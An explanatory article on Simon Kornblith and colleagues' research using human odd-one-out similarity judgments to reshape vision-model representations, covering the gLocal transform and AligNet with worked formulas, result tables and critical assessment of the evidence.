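# Simon Kornblith's work on improving neural representations with human similarity judgments

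## Human similarity judgments and what vision models miss

Simon Kornblith is a machine-learning researcher who studies how neural networks represent images. Between 2023 and 2025, he and his colleagues published two papers on using people's judgments about which pictures are alike to rearrange what a trained vision model has learned. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt et al., 2023) introduced the gLocal transform, a small mathematical adjustment to a finished model. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff et al., *Nature*, November 2025) introduced AligNet, a way of retraining whole models on machine-generated judgments that imitate human ones. Both papers report that the rearranged models agree better with people and also do better at ordinary vision tasks.

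Both papers are joint work. Kornblith is the last of seven listed authors on the 2023 paper, which gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who supervised the work. On the *Nature* paper, Kornblith is fifth of nine. The preprint that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title gives his affiliation as Anthropic, while a university record of the published version lists both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The preprint's contribution statement credits him with methodology, validation, resources, supervision, and reviewing and editing the text. It credits Lukas Muttenthaler, the first author of both papers, with initiating and leading the project.

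"Alignment" has a narrower meaning in this work than in most writing about AI safety. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Kornblith co-authored, defines it as how closely different systems match in the way they represent information internally. The systems could be two people, two networks, or a person and a network. Whether an AI system has acceptable goals or behaves acceptably is a separate problem. A model could group photographs of animals and vehicles exactly as people do and still be used in a harmful product. The *Nature* abstract uses the broad phrase "human-aligned artificial intelligence systems", but the experiments concern similarity judgments and performance on image tasks.

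### Near neighbours and the wider map

A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. The list has 4,096 numbers in VGG, an image classifier from 2014, and 768 in one common version of CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and two images count as similar for the network if their points are close together. The usual measure of closeness is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) or the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling each list so that the squares of its entries add up to one.

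Such a space has both local and global structure. Local structure is which images lie closest to each other, such as the nearest neighbours of a given photograph of a tabby cat. Global structure is how the broad groups are arranged, such as whether animals sit apart from vehicles and whether food sits near drink.

Ordinary training constrains the first of these much more than the second. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, has to place tabby cats where a flat boundary can separate them from everything else, including raccoons. But as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out in the gLocal paper, the categories could be arranged in any way relative to each other. The training objective doesn't directly reward placing tabbies nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

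Contrastive training, the other common method, has a similar gap. It pulls related items together (two crops of one photograph, or a photograph and its caption) and pushes unrelated ones apart. Once a cluster is far enough from all the others, moving it to another equally distant position barely changes the score. Kornblith co-authored SimCLR, one of the best-known contrastive methods, in 2020.

Without being trained to do so, ImageNet models roughly cluster their representations by broader category, probably because related things often look alike. The clustering goes wrong where visual similarity does not match similarity in meaning. In one standard classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined for the *Nature* paper, representations of lizards lay close to those of some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background.

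It is less clear why large image-and-caption models should also have this weakness. The gLocal paper offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. One is that captions may carry too little information about how broad categories relate. The other is that the information may be there, but contrastive training fails to use it because it imposes only local constraints. The global layout could then be partly left over from the network's random initialization. If the second explanation is right, a better training objective might fix the problem without human judgments.

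### Picking the odd one out

Cognitive scientists have long used the odd-one-out task to study how similar people find different images. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which also shows which pair they find most similar. The task avoids some problems with rating scales. Two people may mean different things by "7 out of 10", and neither may be able to easily put a number on how similar a knife is to a table.

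In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a Google DeepMind post about the *Nature* paper, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models tested pick the cat, because their similarity judgments depend more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

The human data for both of Kornblith's papers come from THINGS, a public dataset that Martin Hebart and colleagues built from 1,854 nameable, concrete objects, each represented in the task by one photograph. An early version held 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people; the version used in the two papers holds 4.7 million from 12,340. Even the larger version covers less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects. The 1,854 photographs are also very few compared with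 the hundreds of millions of images used to train CLIP-style models.

THINGS is suitable for studying global structure because its triplets are random. Three objects drawn at random seldom belong to the same narrow category, so a participant rarely has to compare two breeds of dog. The choice usually depends on a broad property that two of the objects share, such as being alive or being edible. For the same reason, THINGS contains little information about fine distinctions.

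Some triplets have an obvious answer (cat, dog, candelabra) and others don't (knife, table, candelabra), so even a perfect model of human judgment could not predict every choice. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly selected triplets. From the disagreement among those responses, they estimated that the highest achievable accuracy, called the noise ceiling, is 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point. Random guessing gets 33.3%, so the usable range is only about 34 percentage points. One unadjusted version of CLIP scores 46.7% in the gLocal paper, about two fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

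### From similarities to choice probabilities

Scoring a model on this task is simple enough: compute the three pairwise similarities, find the largest, and call the remaining image the odd one out. Training requires something smoother, because a bare right-or-wrong answer gives no hint about which direction to move the numbers in. The standard solution is a softmax, a function that converts any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. For three images *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that a particular pair *a*, *b* is the most similar is

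$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij}) + \exp(S_{ik}) + \exp(S_{jk})}$$

where *S* stands for the similarity of a pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives fox and cat a similarity of 2, fox and starfish 1, and cat and starfish 0.5.

| Most similar pair | Similarity | Exponential | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.63 | Starfish |
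| Fox and starfish | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | Cat |
| Cat and starfish | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | Fox |

The starfish is the likeliest odd one out, at 63%. Only the gaps between similarities matter here, since adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. Stretching the gaps makes the model more certain: double all three similarities and the starfish rises to 84%. (The similarities in this example have to be dot products, which can take any size. A cosine never exceeds 1.)

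During fitting, the penalty for each human choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the participant picked the starfish as the odd one out, the penalty is 0.46. If the participant picked the cat, the penalty is 1.46, and the fitting procedure shifts the representations to bring fox and starfish closer together relative to the other pairs. Over millions of choices, the model's similarities move closer to the human ones. The gLocal transform and AligNet both use variations of this formula.

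### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The idea of correcting a network with human judgments is older than either paper. Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths presented a first version in 2016, using only animal pictures, and followed it with a fuller study, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They assembled six sets of 120 photographs (animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set) and collected 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people, who scored the similarity of pairs from 0 to 10. Unadjusted network features predicted these ratings fairly well. But human ratings of the animal pictures formed distinct clusters and an intuitive taxonomy, while the network's similarities did not.

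To address this, they gave each of the network's features its own weight, so that some counted more than others in the comparison. With weights fitted to the human ratings, the features explained nearly twice as much of the variance in ratings held out from the fitting, and most of the missing tree reappeared. The same procedure explained no more than 1% of the variance in scrambled data, which suggests that the improvement did not come from overfitting the model's thousands of weights. The main limitation was that the weights did not generalize across categories, so a set learned on fruits did not work for animals.

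Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, objected to the reweighting itself. A network's individual features are just the axes along which its space happens to be described, and one can rotate those axes without changing anything the classifier is able to do. So why should stretching the space along those particular axes bring it closer to human perception? They allowed a general linear transformation instead, which can stretch the space in any direction and mix features together. On 112,784 comparisons among photographs of birds, the raw features predicted 67.8% of human choices, Peterson's method 78.0%, and their best model 90.3%. Accuracy dropped for photographs that the fitting had not included. And since every picture was of a bird, the result says little about the broad categories where networks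 seem weakest. (Michael Mozer, the last author, later joined Kornblith and Muttenthaler on the *Nature* paper.)

Kornblith, then at Google's Brain team, entered this line of work with *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at ICLR in 2023 and again lists him last. The group scored a wide range of pretrained networks on THINGS to find out what made some more humanlike than others. Neither size nor architecture did, and ImageNet accuracy hardly mattered, with a correlation of only 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy. The training data and objective had much larger effects, with models trained on captions or on very large, varied image collections scoring higher.

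They then fitted a linear transformation to each network, using the softmax above, and tested it on held-out THINGS objects. Agreement with people rose substantially. More importantly, it also rose on two other datasets, although the fitting had used no responses from either. For each of these datasets, 20 people had arranged pictures on a screen so that distance reflected similarity. Peterson and colleagues had failed to get this kind of transfer between fruits and animals. The breadth of THINGS is a plausible reason for the difference, although nobody compared the two approaches directly.

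Even with the transformation, the best networks levelled off at 60 to 61.5% on THINGS, whether they had trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap to 67%. Concepts such as animals and food were easy to recover from the networks, but sports-related and royal objects were harder.

None of this established that a more humanlike model is more useful. In the ICLR paper, Kornblith and his co-authors thought that alignment might help with image search and with transferring a model to new tasks, but they had not tested it. They had also found almost no correlation between how well networks classified images and how humanlike they were, which gave some reason to doubt that human similarity structure matters in practice. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found a U-shaped relationship, which Muttenthaler and colleagues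 describe in their survey. Models that agreed with people either closely or very poorly learned well from few examples, while the ones in between did worst. That study compared models that already differed in how humanlike they were. With the gLocal transform, Kornblith and his co-authors ran a more direct test by changing a model's alignment and measuring the same model's performance before and after.

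## The gLocal transform: changing the broad arrangement and keeping the neighbours

The gLocal transform changes a network's representations without changing the network itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues replace the network's representation of an image, *x*, with *Wx + b*, where *W* is a square matrix that stretches and mixes the numbers in *x*, and *b* is a list of numbers that shifts the result. Both are the same for every image. For a version of CLIP with 768 numbers per image, *W* has about 590,000 entries, but the human data used to fit them cover only 1,854 photographs. Very different matrices match the human choices about equally well. The effect of the transform on all other images depends on the penalties added to the fitting, and the paper compares three versions.

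### Three ways to fit the matrix

All three versions share an alignment loss, which is the odd-one-out penalty averaged over the *n* human choices in THINGS:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p_s, \qquad S_{ij} = (Wx_i+b)^\top(Wx_j+b)$$

where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability that the transformed similarities *S* give to the *s*-th human choice. The *naive transform* adds only a penalty on large entries:

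$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The second term is the sum of the squared entries of *W*, and λ sets its weight. This is a standard way to reduce overfitting, and Muttenthaler and colleagues had used nearly the same method in their ICLR paper. But it pulls *W* towards zero. If an image feature doesn't help predict odd-one-out choices, keeping it raises the penalty without lowering the loss, so fitting *W* shrinks that feature.

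The *global transform* pulls *W* towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead. The identity matrix leaves every representation as it was, and a multiple of it, *cI*, stretches them all by the same factor. Stretching everything equally changes no angles, so (setting *b* aside) each image keeps its nearest neighbours. The penalty is the squared distance from *W* to the closest such matrix:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \lambda\min_{c}\lVert W-cI\rVert_F^2$$

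The best *c* is the average of *W*'s diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries add their squares to the penalty whatever *c* is, and the sum of squared differences between the diagonal entries and *c* is smallest when *c* is their mean.

A representation with only two numbers shows the difference. The naive penalty is 2 (1² + 1²) if both numbers are left unchanged, but only 1 if the second is erased. The global penalty is 0 if both are left unchanged and 0.5 if one is erased. So the naive penalty encourages discarding information, while the global penalty encourages keeping it unless the human data give a reason to change it.

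In preliminary experiments, Muttenthaler and colleagues still saw a trade-off. Pushing alignment as far as possible slightly hurt performance on other tasks, and a very large λ just gave back the original representation. The *gLocal transform* therefore adds a third term, the local loss, which needs no human data. It uses the *m* training images of ImageNet. For each image *i*, a softmax turns its cosine similarities to all the other images into a set of probabilities:

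$$q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The loss compares these probabilities before the transform (*q*\*) and after it (*q*†):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} q^{*}_{ij}\log q^{\dagger}_{ij}$$

The loss is lowest when the two sets match. The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to three others. At τ = 0.1 their probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.2%, so almost all the weight falls on the two close neighbours. At τ = 1 they are 41%, 37% and 22%, so the loss is hardly local.

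The full objective is

$$\min_{W,b}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\min_{c}\lVert W-cI\rVert_F^2$$

where α is the trade-off weight. At α = 1 the human judgments drop out entirely. The group tried values from 0.05 to 1 and kept the settings that best predicted human choices about held-out objects, so performance on the later tasks played no part in the selection. For two of the CLIP models, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 did best, and the temperature made little difference. Because these values lay inside the range they had searched, the group thought it plausible that both the local loss and the identity penalty are necessary. That argument is weak for the local loss, because the range did not include α = 0. Setting α to zero gives the global transform, so the real test is a direct comparison between the two.

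### What moved and what stayed

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well each transform preserved neighbours by first finding the nearest neighbour of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in the original CLIP space. That neighbour was still the closest for 76.3% of images after the gLocal transform, 73.7% after the global transform and only 12.2% after the naive transform. In the examples they examined, the naive transform seemed to discard everything except meaning, while in the original and gLocal spaces an image's neighbours also tended to share its pose, its colours or the number of objects in it.

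For the broad arrangement they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Kornblith, Norouzi, Lee and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to compare what different networks learn. CKA takes the same images in two representations, tabulates all their pairwise similarities in each, and scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. In its linear form, with *X* and *Y* holding one image per row and each column shifted to average zero, it is

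$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* lists it among the most widely used metrics of its kind. The score depends mostly on the directions in which a representation varies most (its leading principal components), which also separate broad groups.

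By this measure, the gLocal and global representations were closer to the naive one than to the original. The same was true when the group kept only the ten leading components. When the group removed those ten and compared the remaining 758, both representations were closer to the original. Training on the human data had therefore rearranged a few dominant directions and left most of the finer ones roughly in place, as the method was meant to do.

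In the original CLIP space, two unrelated THINGS objects, a cat and a traffic light, were slightly closer together (a cosine distance of 0.285, where 0 means the same direction) than two foods, curry and scrambled egg (0.303). The gLocal transform spreads the whole space out, so both distances grew, but the unrelated pair moved much further apart, to 0.982, compared with 0.401 for the foods. The more drastic naive transform reduced the distance between the two foods to 0.005.

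Food and drink were one of the few pairs of categories that moved closer together. Animals moved away from plants less than from any other category. Across all pairs of categories, the changes under the naive and gLocal transforms had a correlation of 0.96, but the gLocal changes varied less in size.

### Few-shot learning and anomaly detection

The group then tested whether the rearranged space is more useful for two tasks, few-shot learning and anomaly detection. For few-shot learning, they trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the representations of five labelled images per class. In anomaly detection, the task is to identify images that don't belong to a "normal" class, given only examples of that class. They scored each test image by its average distance to the five nearest normal examples, treating more distant images as more suspicious. They reported AUROC, which is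 the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, on a scale of 0 to 100 where guessing gives 50.

These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT), a large CLIP model that OpenAI trained on its own collection of captioned images:

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Rank correlation with Peterson and colleagues' ratings | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
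| Mean 5-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Mean anomaly-detection score | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The naive and gLocal transforms agree with human judgments equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 percentage points. Agreement with human judgments is therefore not enough to make a representation useful. The transform's effect on everything the judgments don't cover matters at least as much.

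The few-shot gain of 2.2 points is modest and uneven. Nearly half of the total improvement over the six tasks came from Entity-13, where accuracy rose from 65.34% to 71.94%. This task involves sorting ImageNet photographs into 13 very broad groups, and the test images come from subclasses absent from training. A classifier therefore has to recognise unfamiliar members of a group from five examples of other members, which should be easier if the whole group is close together in the representation. The gain was 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes, and 0.4 points on a dataset of textures.

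Anomaly detection improved more, especially where the normal class changed between training and testing. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five. For the "CIFAR-100 shift" test, Muttenthaler and colleagues used three classes from a group as normal examples and the other two for testing. For example, a detector trained on bears, leopards and lions would have to accept tigers and wolves as normal while rejecting trucks and roses. The score rose from 73.69 to 87.11, the largest gain in the paper's main comparisons.

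The paper also reports a state-of-the-art score of 98.5 for anomaly detection on the 20 larger groups, up from a previous best of 97.34. The transform accounts for only part of this improvement, because the CLIP model behind the result already scored 98.05 without any adjustment. That model was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images.

According to the paper's abstract, the naive approach harms performance on later tasks. This holds for few-shot learning, where it lowered the scores of all three CLIP models in the comparison by between 12 and 20 points. In anomaly detection, it did better than the original representation for two of the three models and worse only for the LAION-2B model, whose score fell from 94.79 to 93.09. The naive transform destroys fine distinctions that a classifier needs to separate 100 narrow classes. One plausible reason it does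 less harm in anomaly detection is that most anomalies in these tests come from quite different categories, so they can often be detected without those distinctions.

The group also tried the transform with Tip-Adapter, an existing method for adapting CLIP to new tasks. Tip-Adapter classifies an image by how close it is to a written description of each class and to the stored labelled examples. With the WIT-trained model, the gLocal transform raised 5-shot accuracy under Tip-Adapter from 68.17% to 77.15% on Entity-13, and from 45.79% to 64.51% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is larger but starts from a poor baseline, since plain logistic regression on the untransformed representation had already reached 72.22%. The group used Tip-Adapter settings tuned for ImageNet. For a CLIP model trained on the smaller LAION-400M collection, the transform lowered all six Tip-Adapter scores.

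### Where the gains disappear

Even without Tip-Adapter, the two LAION-trained models each lost about half a point on CIFAR-100 and about one point on textures, the most fine-grained few-shot tasks. This is not very surprising, since THINGS covers few fine distinctions. These models were also already better at both tasks than the WIT-trained one.

The gLocal transform has a more serious limit with networks trained only on ImageNet. It raised the 5-shot accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 49.27% to 59.18% on Entity-13, a larger gain than for any CLIP model on that dataset. But it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.02% to 51.49% on textures, from 47.17% to 44.26% on scenes, and from 47.99% to 44.75% on CIFAR-100. The accuracy of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, fell by more than seven percentage points on scenes.

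The paper says the gLocal transform did not improve anomaly detection for these networks, but the results in its appendix show that it usually made it worse. Across four ImageNet networks and nine standard tests each, the score fell in 35 of 36 cases, sometimes by more than eight points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform can work only if a representation already captures the concepts people use to organise objects, and that ImageNet representations may not. A linear map can amplify or mix what is present, but it cannot add a missing concept. Their ICLR paper gives this some support, since ImageNet models still trailed caption-trained ones after the linear fit, particularly on sports-related objects.

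However, missing concepts may not fully explain the result for ResNet-50. The simpler global transform, fitted to the same human data, slightly raised the network's average anomaly-detection score from 92.96 to 93.19, while gLocal lowered it to 89.56. An earlier appendix, which the group submitted for peer review as *Supplementary material for "Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments"*, gives a gLocal score of 93.23 for the same network. The original scores are identical in both versions, so the fitted transform must have changed, and the outcome for this network seems to depend heavily on the details of the fit. The other three ImageNet networks got worse under both transforms, which fits the group's explanation of missing concepts better.

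### How much the local loss adds

The comparison between the global and gLocal transforms appears only in the appendix. It matters because the local loss is the part that gives the method half its name, and it requires processing over a million extra images. These are the averages for the CLIP models, with ResNet-50 added:

| Model | Few-shot, global | Few-shot, gLocal | Anomaly, global | Anomaly, gLocal |
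|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (WIT) | 54.63 | 55.00 | 92.12 | 91.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) | 69.92 | 69.91 | 95.49 | 95.19 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 68.80 | 69.40 | 95.72 | 96.08 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 72.00 | 72.27 | 96.33 | 96.65 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 51.32 | 50.55 | 93.19 | 89.56 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues read this as showing larger improvements from gLocal, except in anomaly detection with the two WIT-trained models. But no CLIP average differs by more than 0.6 points in either direction, and the comparison has no error bars. gLocal beat the global transform by somewhat more on the other ImageNet networks (up to 2.3 points), but mostly by reducing the loss in performance.

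Most of the gain in surviving neighbours also comes from the identity penalty. Switching to it from the naive penalty raised the share of neighbours that survived from 12.2% to 73.7%, and adding the local loss raised it by another 2.6 points. In the later AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept the identity penalty and left the local loss out of the linear fit.

### Training on wrong answers

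Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on the content of the human judgments, or whether almost any mild refitting on the THINGS photographs would improve CLIP's representations. They replaced every human choice with one of the two images the participant had not picked, selected at random, and then fitted the gLocal transform to these wrong answers with the same settings.

For all the CLIP models, the resulting representations did slightly worse than the originals on few-shot learning and anomaly detection, and much worse than the ones fitted to real choices. In some cases the fitting barely changed the representation. The group also tried α = 1, which keeps the local loss and the identity penalty but ignores the human choices, and found no benefit either.

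These controls make it unlikely that the procedure alone produces the gains. They are weaker evidence that the information has to come from people, because the wrong answers systematically contradict sensible groupings. In a triplet of two animals and a vehicle, for example, the wrong answer would usually pick one of the animals as the odd one out. A fit to these answers should do badly even if any reasonable set of broad categories would help as much as human judgments do. Answers generated from a dictionary's hierarchy of categories, or from the model's own similarities, would have made a harder test.

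A training objective that needs no human judgments would also have practical advantages because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge, the judgments are expensive to collect and the THINGS images may miss important concepts. The more recent *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) suggests that the choice of objective can make representations much more human-like, though it measures agreement with people rather than few-shot gains. AlexNet-style networks learned from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into just 2 to 64 broad classes, which came from the representations of existing networks or from raw pixels, not from odd-one-out choices. These networks matched the THINGS judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison, many of which had learned from far more data.

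## AligNet: passing human similarity structure from a teacher to other models

The gLocal transform leaves the network frozen. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network on the human choices, using two models and many training settings. In almost every run, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet (the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on one labelled photograph per class) fell below that of the original model.

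The problem is that the human choices cover only 1,854 THINGS photographs. A mid-sized vision model has about 87 million weights and can fit the choices by learning peculiarities of those photographs. According to Lampinen and Greff, large models overfit immediately and forget many of their earlier skills. Even on THINGS, models trained with AligNet matched people more often than directly trained models did, without having trained on any human choices.

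AligNet uses the human data once, to adjust one strong model called the teacher. The teacher then labels millions of new triplets, and other models, called students, train on those labels.

### A teacher fitted to human uncertainty

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a Google model that learned from images and captions much as CLIP did and represents each image with 1,152 numbers. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze its weights and fitted a linear transform on top, keeping the scaled-identity penalty from their earlier work. The main change was the fitting target. The gLocal transform learns from single choices, which don't show how divided people are about a triplet.

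THINGS can't supply those proportions directly because almost every triplet in it has only one answer, so the group estimated them with VICE, a 2022 statistical model of similarity judgments. VICE gives each object a position on a set of dimensions and estimates how uncertain each position is. The group drew 50 random sets of positions that reflected this uncertainty, computed the softmax probabilities for each set, and averaged them.

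The *soft* loss compares these estimated human probabilities, *p*\*, with the model's probabilities, *q*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\ \sum_{\text{pairs}} p^{*}_{s}\log\frac{p^{*}_{s}}{q_{s}}$$

The inner sum covers the three possible pairs in a triplet. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

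In the earlier example, the model gave the starfish a 63% chance of being the odd one out, the cat 23% and the fox 14%. If one participant picked the starfish, the *hard* loss is about 0.46, and the model can reduce it by becoming more certain of the starfish. If 50% of people would pick the starfish, 30% the cat and 20% the fox (these numbers are also invented), the *soft* loss is about 0.03, and the model reduces it by becoming *less* certain. With many answers per triplet, the hard loss would also move the model toward these percentages, because some participants would pick the cat or the fox. With one answer per triplet, the fit has to average over similar triplets instead.

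The transform raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%. The noise ceiling is 66.67% by the *Nature* paper's estimate.

### Ten million new triplets

The group next ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training images through the adjusted teacher and sorted the representations into 500 clusters with *k*-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points. Each AligNet triplet contains two images from one cluster and one from another. The group generated ten million triplets and recorded the teacher's similarity for each pair of images in a triplet. They found that using more triplets did not further improve results on later tasks.

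Students trained on triplets drawn entirely at random had consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy. A likely reason is that random triplets almost never contain a close pair. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so only about three random triplets in a thousand include two images from the same class. A student would get many comparisons like one between a teapot, a lizard and a bus, but very little information about which images belong close together. The THINGS triplets are random too, but this probably matters less for the teacher because its weights are frozen and the penalty keeps its transform fairly simple.

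The group also tried choosing the close pair by ImageNet class label instead of by cluster. The results were almost the same, so the method doesn't need labelled images.

### Training the students

The main students were seven vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches together. Three of them, ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L (small, base and large), had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. DINOv1 and DINOv2 had learned from images alone, CapPa from writing captions, and SigLIP-B, a smaller relative of the teacher, from matching images to captions. Each student minimizes

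$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\ \sum_{\text{pairs}} p^{\text{teacher}}_{s}\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}_{s}}{p^{\text{student}}_{s}} \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

where *B* is the number of triplets in a training batch, θ is the student's current weights and θ<sub>0</sub> is its weights before this training began. The first term is the same divergence as before, with the teacher in place of the human estimates. The second discourages the student from moving far from its original weights, much as the identity penalty keeps the linear transform from discarding information. Before applying the softmax, the group divides the student's similarities by 100, a value they found by trial. The student therefore needs a gap of 100 between two similarities to express what the teacher expresses with a gap of 1.

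Because all the weights can change, a student can learn distinctions that a linear transform could not extract from it. These are the accuracies on THINGS for the original models, for the same models with only the soft linear transform, and after AligNet training:

| Student | Original | Linear transform only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.92% | 45.47% | 60.45% |
| ViT-L | 34.84% | 44.40% | 60.75% |
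| DINOv1 | 46.75% | 56.80% | 60.56% |
| DINOv2 | 51.24% | 60.51% | 62.13% |
| SigLIP-B | 43.20% | 61.53% | 62.54% |

Nearly all of SigLIP-B's improvement came from the linear transform, with retraining adding one percentage point, while retraining added 15 points for ViT-B. This fits the group's earlier conjecture that networks trained only on ImageNet lack some of the concepts people use. But the students also learn from a teacher trained on far more varied data, so the human judgments can't account for all of the improvement.

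The improvement carried over to human data that neither teacher nor students had trained on. In one dataset where people arranged pictures on a screen, the rank correlation between ViT-B's similarities and human similarity judgments rose from 0.056 to 0.748. On Peterson and colleagues' mixed set of pictures, it rose from 0.092 to 0.702. Within single categories, agreement improved for animals and cars, but there was no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

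### Agreement at three levels of similarity

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, so the group collected a new dataset, Levels, first described in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024). Its coarse-grained triplets show three different categories, its fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and its class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The group sampled evenly from 717 broader classes to keep ImageNet's many dog and bird classes from dominating.

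The final dataset has answers from 473 people. The group excluded 35 others, mostly for failing attention checks or responding too slowly. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. A model's accuracy is how often it picks the same image as the majority of those five people. The photographs come from ImageNet, like those in the AligNet triplets, so Levels tests the students on new human judgments but not on a new type of picture.

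| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.10 → 67.72% | 46.04 → 60.02% | 88.73 → 93.99% |
| ViT-L | 35.45 → 68.60% | 40.75 → 59.51% | 93.67 → 94.24% |
| DINOv1 | 52.44 → 65.70% | 62.92 → 62.92% | 90.09 → 94.03% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38 → 68.56% | 57.72 → 62.24% | 89.74 → 93.45% |
| SigLIP-B | 46.88 → 68.47% | 53.44 → 60.94% | 81.96 → 93.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (not retrained) | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
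| Human noise ceiling | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

(These are the figures from the preprint's detailed results. In the *Nature* text, Muttenthaler and colleagues give 65.70% as the aligned coarse-grained score of ViT-B, not DINOv1, and 93.24% as the aligned class-boundary score of ViT-L. The second looks like a misprint, because it would be a fall from 93.67%, and the same paragraph reports a small gain.)

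The largest gains are at the coarse-grained level, as the group had predicted. ViT-B and ViT-L started there only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, reports an improvement of up to 93.5%. That is ViT-L's relative gain on coarse-grained triplets, an increase of 33 percentage points.

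The fine-grained gains are more surprising, because the human data contain few fine distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the students improve by combining people's broad categories with the teacher's representation of close neighbours. DINOv1, already the best model at this level, did not improve.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a Google model that handles images and text. The group showed it the three pictures in sequence and asked for an answer before any explanation. The *Nature* paper describes it as substantially worse than the aligned models, but it beat five of the seven main students on fine-grained triplets. These are 2025 results, and newer models may well score higher. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text towards 66 dimensions derived from the human choices in THINGS. The models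 agreed more with human similarity judgments and stayed competitive on standard benchmarks.

### Why a model can beat the human ceiling

All the aligned models scored above the ceiling on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets. The ceiling measures how well each person's answer predicts the majority answer of the other four, so exceeding it doesn't mean that the models see better than people.

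Suppose that 60% of people would pick the starfish as the odd one out and 40% would pick the cat. A model that always picks the starfish will match the majority of five people about 68% of the time. One person will match the majority of four others only about 53% of the time (if ties are split at random), because that person is sometimes in the minority. A model can therefore beat the ceiling by always giving the most common answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, treats a similar human limit as the practical maximum on its odd-one-out task, on the grounds that exceeding it isn't meaningful.

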